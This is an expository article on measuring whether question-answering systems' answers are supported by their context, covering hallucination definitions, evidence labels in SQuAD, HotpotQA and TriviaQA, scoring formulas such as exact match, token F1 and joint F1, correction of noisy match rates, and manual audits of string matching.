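# Measuring whether an answer is supported: groundedness in question answering with and without annotated evidence

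## What it means for an answer to be supported, and what datasets record about it

In question answering, a system takes a question in ordinary words and returns an answer. Some systems answer from memory, using what a language model learned in training. Others first receive a text or search for one, and the text they have when they answer is called their context. When the search results go to a language model, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

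Evaluators can judge an answer's correctness or its groundedness. Correctness is agreement with the truth, which in practice means agreement with the gold answer, the reference answer that a dataset supplies for a question. Groundedness is the degree to which a specified body of text supports what the answer says, whether or not the answer is true. Someone who asks what a particular contract provides needs an answer grounded in that contract rather than a good guess about contracts in general.

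### Two senses of "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" for either kind of failure. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucination (false content) from faithfulness hallucination (content that departs from the prompt or the context), and notes that the field has several such overlapping schemes.

The first sense does not involve a text. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked language models 6,000 questions without context or tools, told them that declining was better than answering wrongly, and had another model compare each reply with the gold answer. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination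 rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, use the second sense. They instruct models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looks up the source and checks that it exists and that its content supports the claim. In one case, a model cited a real paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. The claim therefore counts as a hallucination even though the citation is genuine. The "hallucination rate" in *HALLUHARD* is the share of checked claims that fail, so both its numerator and its denominator differ from those of the rate in AA-Omniscience.

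Models can also rank differently on groundedness and factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on staying within a supplied document and 57.1% on factual questions answered from memory, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but the reversal of the models' order is informative.

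The two senses get tangled when an evaluator treats the gold answer as if it were the evidence. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set the resulting confusion out formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the set of gold answers, and *c* any single claim that *a* makes. Write $R \models c$ when *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and $R \models \neg c$ when *R* contradicts it. An evaluator can then call the answer a hallucination under either of two rules:

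$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

Suppose the question is who wrote the film *Gigli*, the gold answer is "Martin Brest", and a system replies "Martin Brest, who also directed it". The addition is true but absent from the gold answer, so the reply is a hallucination under the first rule but not under the second. Valjakka and colleagues accept the first rule where a task supplies real evidence, as in summarising a document, but they object to benchmarks that aim to measure truth and apply that rule to a gold answer of a few words.

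Even work on the context itself may rely on the first sense. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies whether retrieved text holds enough information to answer a question, but sorts replies into "correct", "abstain" and "hallucinate" by comparing them with the gold answer.

### Correctness crossed with support

Correctness and support are independent, so an answer can be correct or wrong, and supported or unsupported, in any of four combinations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two short documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's night-life. The wrong answers below are invented additions to this example.

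| | Context supports the answer | Context does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The context gives Berlin as the capital; the system answers "Berlin". | The context praises Berlin's night-life; the system answers "Berlin". |
| **Wrong answer** | The context is an old almanac that gives Bonn as the capital; the system answers "Bonn". | The context praises Berlin's night-life; the system answers "Munich". |

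An accuracy score cannot detect the case at top right. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, describe this case in language models that label texts for social scientists. For example, a text names a famous actor without mentioning any work, and the instructions ask for the occupation that the text states or implies. A model that replies "actor" gives the person's real occupation, but the text doesn't support it. Wang and Song call such a label "factually correct but methodologically invalid". They built texts of this kind around 995 public figures and tested three models. One model filled the gaps from memory, and 98.6% of the labels it supplied this way were true of the famous person, so a check against an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them.

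Commercial RAG products behaved in the same way in a small test. For *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Do Rosario, Younes and Pires loaded three products with one web document for each of the 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned selection from SimpleQA. For 18 questions, the document lacked the answer. Three repeats of these questions gave 54 trials per product. Google's product answered 53 times and was right 33 times, OpenAI's answered 12 times and was right 6 times, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times and was right 6 times. Ordinary accuracy credits all 45 right answers, but *Why RAGs Hallucinate* counts each as a "grounding violation", a term it keeps separate from "factual hallucination". The three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to rank the products closely, but the results do show that products on sale sometimes give right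 answers that the supplied documents don't contain.

The bottom-left case is the reverse. The system that answers "Bonn" has read its almanac correctly, but the almanac is wrong. Sometimes the gold answer is at fault instead. Joren and colleagues found replies marked wrong because the gold answer conflicted with the source. This can happen, for instance, when two people share a name and the gold answer is about one of them while the context is about the other.

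The right-hand column covers two situations that a yes-or-no label does not distinguish. The text may contradict the answer, or it may not address it. Wang and Song's models never chose the remembered fact when the text contradicted it. They chose it only when the text did not address it, so a test built entirely from contradictions would have missed the error.

### Three questions inside one score

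"Groundedness" is often reported as a single number, which can measure whether the context contains enough support for an answer, whether the cited passage supports the system's answer, or whether the system relied on that passage.

Sufficiency is a property of a question and a context, independent of any system's answer. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. One of their examples asks what country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The definition requires no gold answer, and it allows the context to support a false one. This makes sufficiency looser than entailment, which tests whether a text supports one particular answer.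 A context that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer from the one being tested.

A system can also answer correctly when its context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models did so in 35–62% of such cases. They attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

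The second question concerns attribution, the pairing of a statement with a source said to support it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct when the cited document supports the statement, which anyone with both texts can check. They call it faithful only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training, then searches for a document that agrees. Its output is identical, including the citation, to that of a model that took the answer from the document, so reading the output cannot show which model relied on the document.

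Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give an example of the difference in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the first of five passages, an article on Ledger that supports the answer. They then appended four words from the model's reply ("Heath Ledger plays the") to the fourth passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. The context was sufficient both times, but only the first citation was correct. The second citation also doesn't show what the model relied on, since the model had given the same answer before the four words were added. The experiment doesn't establish whether the answer came from the Ledger article or from the model's memory.

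Comparing an answer with the whole context therefore tests only whether that context supports the answer. A high score does not show whether the citation points to the right passage or whether the system used that passage. The evaluator also cannot tell whether a low score resulted from insufficient context or from the system misreading it.

### What evidence labels record

Datasets differ in how much they record about support, and the record sets a limit on what an evaluator can check without new work.

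SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, marks an answer span, the stretch of text in a passage that states the gold answer. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia paragraph, asked them to write questions about it, and had them highlight the smallest segment that answered each one. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs. For a paragraph on meteorology, one question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the span is "gravity". An evaluator knows from the span that a person read the paragraph and found the answer there. But the support for the answer is in the words around the span, which connect falling precipitation to gravity, and the label does not mark them. Sometimes those words are in another sentence. When Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 examples by hand, 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences. The label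 also does not record whether other passages support the answer equally well.

HotpotQA goes further and marks the sentences that annotators judged necessary to reach the answer, which it calls "supporting facts". Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, gave workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles, asked them to write a question that required both, and then asked which sentences they had used. One question asks which band a member of Mother Love Bone, who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out, had belonged to earlier. The answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs, and together they lead from the album to the singer Andrew Wood and from Wood to his earlier band. An evaluator can compare the sentences a system chooses with that list, but some sentences on the list may not be necessary. One of the five says that Mother Love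 Bone formed in Seattle in 1987, which adds little to the argument except the band's name, already given in the paragraph's heading. The list also doesn't show whether a different set of sentences would have supported the answer as well.

TriviaQA has far more text per question, with far less human judgement about it. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took about 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia websites, then gathered documents by searching the web for each question and collecting Wikipedia pages on the people and things it mentions. A program then discarded every document that lacked the answer string. This is distant supervision, which means labelling a passage as evidence because it contains the gold answer, without anyone reading it. The label records only that the string occurs somewhere in a document, and the documents average 2,895 words. It does not record where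 the support is or whether there is any. From their own check, Joshi and colleagues estimate that such documents answer the question over 75% of the time.

Many datasets supply no evidence. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) uses three that contain only questions and answers (CuratedTREC, WebQuestions and WikiMovies). Other datasets originally included evidence, which researchers later removed. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) creates "open" versions of five datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA, by keeping the questions and answer strings and dropping the passages. It treats the source of evidence as the system builder's choice. An evaluator can score correctness on such data, but groundedness is undefined until someone specifies a text to check the answer against.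 Two evaluators who specify different texts may reach different verdicts on the same answer.

None of these labels shows whether a system relied on the texts, because annotators and filters assigned the labels before the system under test produced any answers. They describe only the questions and texts.

### One question, two passages

A TriviaQA question shows how little a matching string can establish. It asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture Aegean islands in the Second World War. The gold answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.

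Joshi and colleagues print an excerpt that supports this answer. Its first sentence describes the campaign, and its second identifies the failed campaign as the inspiration for a 1957 novel, *The Guns of Navarone*, and a successful 1961 film "of the same name". These two sentences are enough for a reader to get from the question to the answer. The answer string appears only as the novel's title, so the reader needs the closing words to know that the film shares it. An answer span would mark only the title, while a list of supporting sentences would probably include both sentences, because "the failed campaign" in the second refers back to the first.

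Another passage, in a footnote, describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American adventure war film directed by J. Lee Thompson, but does not mention the campaign or what inspired the film. A reader might guess the answer from this passage but could not use it to justify the guess. Both passages pass an answer-in-context match, which counts an answer as supported if its string occurs in the context.

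A short answer is more likely to appear by chance in a passage that doesn't support it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts Alabama has, where the answer is "seven". One passage states that Alabama has seven congressional districts, while another contains the word because Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods.

Suppose a system receives only the footnote's passage, answers "The Guns of Navarone" and cites the passage. The answer is correct, the answer string appears in the passage, and the citation points to a real text about the right film. But the context is insufficient and the citation fails, because nothing in the passage connects the film with the Dodecanese. It is also unclear whether the system relied on the passage. It may have used information about the film's history from its training and ignored the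 passage, or it may have picked the only film title in the passage. In the second case, it relied on a passage that did not support its answer.

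## How scores are calculated from answer spans, supporting sentences and string matches

A reader can tell the two passages on *The Guns of Navarone* apart, but evaluators with thousands of questions rarely read every passage, so they calculate a score from whatever the dataset records. If the dataset has only a gold answer, they can compare it with the system's answer or search the context for it. If supporting sentences are marked, they can also compare the marked sentence numbers with the system's.

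### Comparing the answer with the gold answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD with two measures that later datasets adopted. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer equals a gold answer after normalisation, which removes trivial differences of form, and 0 otherwise. HotpotQA's evaluation script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, normalises a string in four steps. It changes capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. Writing $N$ for these steps, $a$ for the system's answer and $g$ for a gold answer:

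$$\text{EM}(a,g) = 1 \ \text{ if } N(a) = N(g), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Normalisation can make a wrong answer match the gold answer, or fail to make a right one match. One gold answer in HotpotQA is "79.92 million". Normalisation deletes punctuation, including the decimal point, so a reply of "7,992 million" counts as an exact match although it is a hundred times too large. More often, a right answer fails to match. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced two question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the gold answer was "zero".

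Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each normalised answer as a bag of tokens (here, words), ignoring their order. If $n$ is the number of tokens the two answers share, and $|a|$ and $|g|$ are their lengths in tokens, then precision $P$, recall $R$ and their harmonic mean $F_1$ are:

$$P = \frac{n}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{n}{|g|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When a question has several gold answers, the evaluator takes the highest F1 among them and then averages over questions. In one example from SQuAD, one human annotator answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough". With the longer phrase as the gold answer, the shorter one has precision 1 and recall 2/4, so its F1 is 0.67 and its exact match is 0. Such differences explain most of the gap between the annotators' exact match of 77.0% and F1 of 86.8%.

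F1 gives partial credit for shared words, whatever the reply means. If the gold answer is "guilty" and a system replies "not guilty", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is again 0.67. HotpotQA's script prevents this on yes-or-no questions by giving 0 to any reply other than the exact word, so "Yes, they are" scores 0 even when the gold answer is "yes".

Exact match and token F1 measure correctness. Neither formula takes the context as an input, so the scores can't be used to answer any of the three questions about support (sufficiency, attribution and reliance).

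### Searching the context for the answer

An answer-in-context match brings the context in. DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, includes a version that returns true if any passage in the context contains any gold answer. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Convert accented characters to a single Unicode form, so that two encodings of "é" count as the same character.
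2. Split the passage and the gold answer into tokens, which are runs of letters and digits or single punctuation marks.
3. Change every token to lower case.
4. Look for the gold answer's tokens in the passage, in order and without a gap.

Some versions, including DSPy's, also normalise the strings first. Because the search compares whole tokens, "seven" doesn't match "seventeen", though it would in a plain character search. It still matches the "seven" in the sentence about states that tax food. Accents are kept, so "Beyonce" doesn't match "Beyoncé".

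The score over a dataset is the share of questions with a match. It is a rough test of sufficiency for the gold answer only. DSPy's version does not use the system's own reply, so a system that replies "Munich" to the question about Germany's capital still gets a match if its context contains "Berlin". To check a citation, an evaluator has to search the cited passage for the system's own answer instead. The Navarone footnote would still pass that check, and neither version measures reliance.

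Adding text to the context also can't lower the score, because it can add a match but not remove one. Systems that retrieve more text therefore have an advantage, even when the extra text isn't useful. Chen and colleagues used the measure to test the search component of DrQA, a system that answers questions from the whole of Wikipedia. For 77.8% of SQuAD questions, the answer string appeared somewhere in the top five articles. The complete system's exact match on the same question set was at most 29.8%. Some of that gap comes from the reading component, which made mistakes even when given the right paragraph. Some may come from articles that contain the string in an unrelated sentence, but the retrieval score doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

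Chen and colleagues used a stricter match for training data. They discarded any paragraph that lacked a named entity from the question, then ranked the remaining matches by how many words the question shared with a 20-token window of text. The entity rule would exclude the Navarone footnote, assuming the software recognised "Dodecanese Campaign" as a name, but not the sentence on food taxes, which names Alabama.

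The method does not work for yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues found that 6 of 100 sampled HotpotQA questions were of this type, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The supporting text lists the members of each band and need not contain the word "yes". The word "no" often appears in ordinary prose for unrelated reasons.

### Searching the source for quotations

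Some systems quote their evidence, and an evaluator can then check whether the quotations are genuine. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, applied such a check to a related task. They asked a small language model to list the events, hazards and other safety concepts in 300 accident reports and to copy out the words that supported each one. The score is the share of quoted spans that occur word for word in the report:

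$$\text{grounding rate} = \frac{\text{quoted spans found verbatim in the source}}{\text{all quoted spans}} \times 100$$

The rate is undefined when there are no quotations. A system can score 100 by quoting a single phrase correctly, so the rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the system quoted.

Nanyonga and colleagues note that the rate establishes only that the quoted words are present in the report. A model might label something a hazard and quote "On final approach", which appears in the report but isn't evidence of a hazard. A span that fails the test may still be a faithful paraphrase. In their results, the rate also changed without a clear change in accuracy. It was 59.45% when the prompt's worked examples resembled the report being analyzed, and 54.02% with a fixed set of examples. The accuracy of the concepts, measured by F1 against expert annotations, differed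 by only 0.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.92 to 2.40).

Checking whether a quotation appears in the source helps assess attribution, because a quotation that isn't there can't be a correct citation. A match doesn't establish that the quotation supports the answer, that the context is sufficient, or that the model used the quoted words to produce its answer.

### Comparing cited sentences with marked sentences

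HotpotQA asks a system to list its supporting sentences along with its answer. Let $K$ be the set of sentences the system cites and $M$ the set the annotator marked. Precision is the share of cited sentences that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked sentences that the system cited:

$$P^{(\text{sup})} = \frac{|K \cap M|}{|K|}, \qquad R^{(\text{sup})} = \frac{|K \cap M|}{|M|}$$

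F1 combines precision and recall as before, and exact match requires $K = M$. The script compares the sentences' identifiers, not their words, so every marked sentence carries equal weight.

Supporting-sentence scores come closest to measuring attribution, but they measure agreement with one annotator's list. The baseline system that Yang and colleagues trained in 2018 had an answer F1 of 59.0% and a sentence F1 of 66.6%. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HotpotQA questions in the same format, with two relevant paragraphs among eight distracting ones. Its answer F1 was 81.7%, but its sentence F1 was only 63.1%. The question samples differ, so the small gap in sentence F1 may not be real. Given its much higher answer F1, Claude was probably better at finding evidence. The 2018 system probably scored as well on sentences because it had trained on tens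 of thousands of annotators' lists and had learned which sentences they tended to mark. When Rhodes and Kang added instructions drawn from GPT-4o's graded answers, including advice on which sentences to cite, Claude's sentence F1 rose by 2.4 points while its answer F1 barely changed.

Listing supporting sentences doesn't show that the system relied on them either. In the 2018 baseline, one component chose the answer and a separate classifier estimated, for each sentence, the probability that an annotator had marked it. The two shared their lower layers, but nothing required the answer to come from the listed sentences. In the published test scores, the system matched the gold answer exactly on 45.5% of questions, listed exactly the marked sentences on 22.2%, and did both on 12.0%. It listed exactly the marked sentences about 26% of the time when its answer matched and about 19% of the time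 when it didn't. By this rough check, the connection between the two outputs was fairly weak.

### Combining the answer and the sentences

HotpotQA's joint F1 combines the two tasks in one number. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, then takes the harmonic mean of the products:

$$P^{(\text{joint})} = P^{(\text{ans})}P^{(\text{sup})}, \qquad R^{(\text{joint})} = R^{(\text{ans})}R^{(\text{sup})}$$

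$$F_1^{(\text{joint})} = \frac{2\,P^{(\text{joint})}R^{(\text{joint})}}{P^{(\text{joint})}+R^{(\text{joint})}}$$

The dataset's score is the average over all questions. A question without an answer or without a list of sentences counts as 0. Joint exact match is 1 only if both the answer and the list match exactly.

Rhodes and Kang describe joint F1 as answer F1 multiplied by sentence F1, which differs from HotpotQA's formula. Suppose the answer has precision 1 and recall 0.5, while the supporting sentences have precision 0.5 and recall 1. Each F1 is 0.67 and their product is 0.44, but HotpotQA's formula gives 0.50. If the sentences instead have precision 1 and recall 0.5, the product is still 0.44, but HotpotQA's formula gives 0.40. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable unless every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong.

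Joint F1 also combines correctness and support in one score, so an answer that shares no token with the gold answer gets 0 however good the cited evidence is. The system that reads "Bonn" in an old almanac and cites the right line gets the same 0 as a system that invents both its answer and its citation.

### Testing whether the whole marked set was retrieved

Marked sentences can also serve to test the context. Let $T$ be the set of sentences that a search has placed in the context. The all-or-nothing test is:

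$$\text{complete} = 1 \ \text{ if } M \subseteq T, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Checking only whether the context contains the complete set of evidence requires a recall of 1 and disregards precision, so a system could pass by retrieving all of Wikipedia. For a fair comparison, evaluators have to hold the size of the context fixed. *More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026) did so on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, for which the evidence could be anywhere in a large Wikipedia collection. One method filled the context with the passages that ranked highest for the question. The other used part of the same allowance for passages linked to those already chosen. The second method retrieved the complete set for 1,952 questions where the first did not, and the first did so for 192 where the second did not, a net gain of 23.8 percentage points for the second method.

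The gain was 28.7 points on questions where one article leads to another, as Mother Love Bone leads to Malfunkshun, and 4.2 points on questions that compare two things. This difference makes sense because a search engine is unlikely to rank an article on a Malfunkshun album highly for a question about Mother Love Bone.

This score bears more directly on sufficiency than any other calculated from marked sentences. If the annotator marked enough sentences to answer the question, a context that contains all of them is sufficient. A sufficient context can still fail the test if it lacks one dispensable sentence or supports the answer with different sentences that nobody marked. Nguy adds that a context missing one marked sentence scores the same as a context missing all of them, and that the test doesn't measure what a system does with the evidence it receives. It therefore can't assess the system's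 citations or its reliance on the evidence.

### The Malfunkshun question, scored

HotpotQA's question about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out shows how these scores come apart. The annotator marked sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the following eight, given here in paraphrase:

1. *Return to Olympus* is the only album by Malfunkshun.
2. It came out after the band had split and after its lead singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died in 1990.
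3. Stone Gossard compiled the songs and released the album.
4. Mother Love Bone formed in Seattle in 1987.
5. The band was active from 1987 to 1990.
6. Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped it to the top of the Seattle scene.
7. Wood died days before the scheduled release of its debut album, "Apple".
8. The album came out a few months later.

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun". Answer precision and recall are both 1, so joint F1 equals sentence F1. If the system cites sentences 1, 2, 6 and 7, all four are on the annotator's list of five:

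$$P = \frac{4}{4} = 1, \qquad R = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.8}{1.8} = 0.889$$

If it cites sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7 instead, the calculation is identical. But the first list omits only sentence 4, which a reader can arguably do without, while the second omits the only sentence that names Malfunkshun, so a reader learns that Wood had sung in an earlier band but not which one.

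The table adds some other selections. The last three columns treat the listed sentences as if they were the whole context.

| Sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answer string present | All five present | Enough to reach the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.889 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.889 | No | No | No |
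| All eight | 0.625 | 1 | 0.769 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.750 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.333 | Yes | No | No |

Sentences 1, 2 and 7 are arguably all that a reader needs. Sentence 7 identifies the member who died as Wood, sentence 2 connects Wood with both bands, and sentence 1 names the earlier band. This selection has an F1 of 0.750, lower than the 0.889 of the selection that leaves out the answer. The string match rejects the selection without the answer, but it accepts sentence 1 alone, which mentions neither Wood nor Mother Love Bone. The all-or-nothing test accepts no insufficient selection here, but it rejects two sufficient ones.

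Reporting several scores together would help in this case. A list of supporting sentences that has an F1 of 0.889 but doesn't contain the answer string is suspicious, and you couldn't tell that from either score alone. This only works when the answer should appear in the text as a string and someone has marked the supporting sentences in the dataset.

### How false matches distort a reported rate

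When a dataset has no annotated supporting sentences, evaluators often have only the string match, and they may report the share of answers that pass it as the share that are supported. The error in that figure can be derived with a little algebra.

Let $p$ be the true share of a system's answers that its context supports. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the share of supported answers that the match passes. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of unsupported answers that the match also passes. Supported answers make up $p$ of the total and contribute $sp$ to the passes. Unsupported answers make up $1-p$ and contribute $f(1-p)$. The observed share $o$ is the sum:

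$$o = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

Even a system without a single supported answer would therefore have an observed share of $f$. Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s-f$ recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

The same formula corrects the results of an imperfect medical screening test, where $s$ is called sensitivity and $1-f$ is called specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

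The correction depends on four assumptions. Each answer must be either supported or unsupported. The match must pass supported answers more often than unsupported ones, so that $s-f$ is above zero. The evaluator must know $s$ and $f$, or estimate them from a human-labelled sample, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Finally, the two rates must be the same in the labelled sample as in the data to be corrected, which is often much larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's error rates from 164 pairs of peer-review comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. It also set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share was below the false-positive rate, since the formula would otherwise return a negative number.

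Errors in the observed share do less harm to a comparison if both systems have the same $s$ and $f$. The term $f$ then cancels when one observed share is subtracted from the other:

$$o_B - o_A = (s-f)(p_B - p_A)$$

If a pass-or-fail match has the same error rates for two systems, the measured gap between them is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. For example, if the match accepts a fraction $s=0.9$ of correct answers and $f=0.2$ of wrong ones, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on models that design drugs, gives this result for two groups of molecules. *Quasar* suggests that comparing systems on its own imperfect answer scores "may still be meaningful", and equal error rates are enough to make this true for a pass-or-fail match.

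Different systems may well have different false-positive rates, however. Suppose system A fills its context with many long passages and system B retrieves a few short ones. A common word or number is more likely to turn up by accident in A's context. With invented figures:

| | True share $p$ | Detection rate $s$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Observed share $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 |
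| System B | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 |

More of B's answers are supported, but A scores higher. Reporting the share of answers that fail the match as a hallucination rate would give 26% for A and 31% for B, when 40% of A's answers and 30% of B's are actually unsupported. B's figure is nearly right only because its two kinds of error almost cancel. Of all B's answers, 7% are supported but fail the match, and 6% are unsupported but pass it. A rate can therefore be accurate even when verdicts on individual answers are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a real example. An automatic judge made 24 errors, but the rate was off by only 4 points because 8 errors went one way and 16 the other.

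Applying the inverse formula with each system's own $f$ recovers 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. Using a single averaged $f$ of 0.35 instead gives corrected shares of 0.71 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the gap in the wrong direction from 5 points to 9.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a very similar case. Two language models graded the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions whose right answers were known. The graders judged correctness rather than support, but the algebra is the same. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the two graders' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones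 for Gemma than for Qwen.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With one grader, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The intervals are wide because the correction divides by $s-f$, which magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator. For system A above, $s-f$ is 0.4, so an error of 1 point in the observed share becomes an error of 2.5 points in the corrected share.

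Small labelled samples also cause problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether the films and products that models recommended existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

To work out $s$ and $f$, someone has to read a sample of the passages that match and a sample of those that don't, and decide which support the answer. Neither value can be worked out from the strings alone.

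## Manual audits of string matching

Several research teams have audited string matching by hand, mostly on small samples of their own data. Some checked whether passages that contained a gold answer gave any evidence for it. Others checked whether system outputs that didn't match the gold answer were actually false. Evaluators use both kinds of match to measure "hallucination", but only matching against a passage involves a source text.

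### How DrQA used string matches

Chen and colleagues used string matches both to train DrQA's reading component and to score its search component. The reading component needed passages with marked answers to learn from, but three of the four datasets had only questions and answers. Chen and colleagues found passages for these by searching Wikipedia with each question and filtering the paragraphs of the top five articles. A paragraph had to contain the gold answer and the question's named entities, and be 25 to 1,500 characters long. They then kept up to five paragraphs with the highest word overlap with the question, and discarded the question if no paragraph overlapped with it.

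After these filters, the 96,185 training questions in WikiMovies produced only 36,301 pairs of a question and a paragraph, so at least 62% of the questions produced none. Training on the pairs that passed raised exact match from 24.5% to 34.3% on WikiMovies and from 11.8% to 19.5% on WebQuestions. These gains don't show how many of the labels were right, because a model can learn from partly wrong labels as long as the errors aren't systematic. Chen and colleagues give one correct example per dataset and no error rate.

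"Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions" scored DrQA's search component by whether the retrieved text contained the answer string, without any of these filters. By this measure, DrQA's search beat Wikipedia's own search engine on all four datasets, by 70.3% to 61.7% on WikiMovies but only by 74.4% to 73.7% on WebQuestions.

A match somewhere in an article is weak evidence even when the article is the right one. The reading component reached an exact match of 69.5% when given the correct SQuAD paragraph, but only 49.4% when given the whole article that contained it. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to sentences on the same topic that look as if they answer the question.

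### The TriviaQA audit

Joshi and colleagues ran a much larger check on TriviaQA. They asked one annotator to answer 986 questions from Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from web documents, all of which had passed the string filter. The annotator had to answer if the text contained the minimal set of facts needed and abstain otherwise. The annotator's answers matched the gold answers for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. (The paper also gives these figures as 79.6% and 75.3%.) So for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions, the documents contained the answer string but the annotator didn't get the gold answer from them.

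With samples of this size, chance could shift the result by only about 2.5 percentage points either way. The annotator's instructions matter more. Trivia questions often contain several clues, and the annotator could rely on any clue that was enough to identify the answer. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. A document that says only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City was accepted. The annotator also ignored time references such as "this year". An annotator who required the text to confirm every clue would have accepted fewer documents.

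A single reader of long documents can overlook evidence, and without a second annotator we can't tell how often that happened. The published counts also don't fully match. Joshi and colleagues kept the correctly answered questions as "verified" test sets. The 1,055 verified web questions are 78% of the web sample, close to the reported figure, but the 881 verified Wikipedia questions are 89% of the Wikipedia sample.

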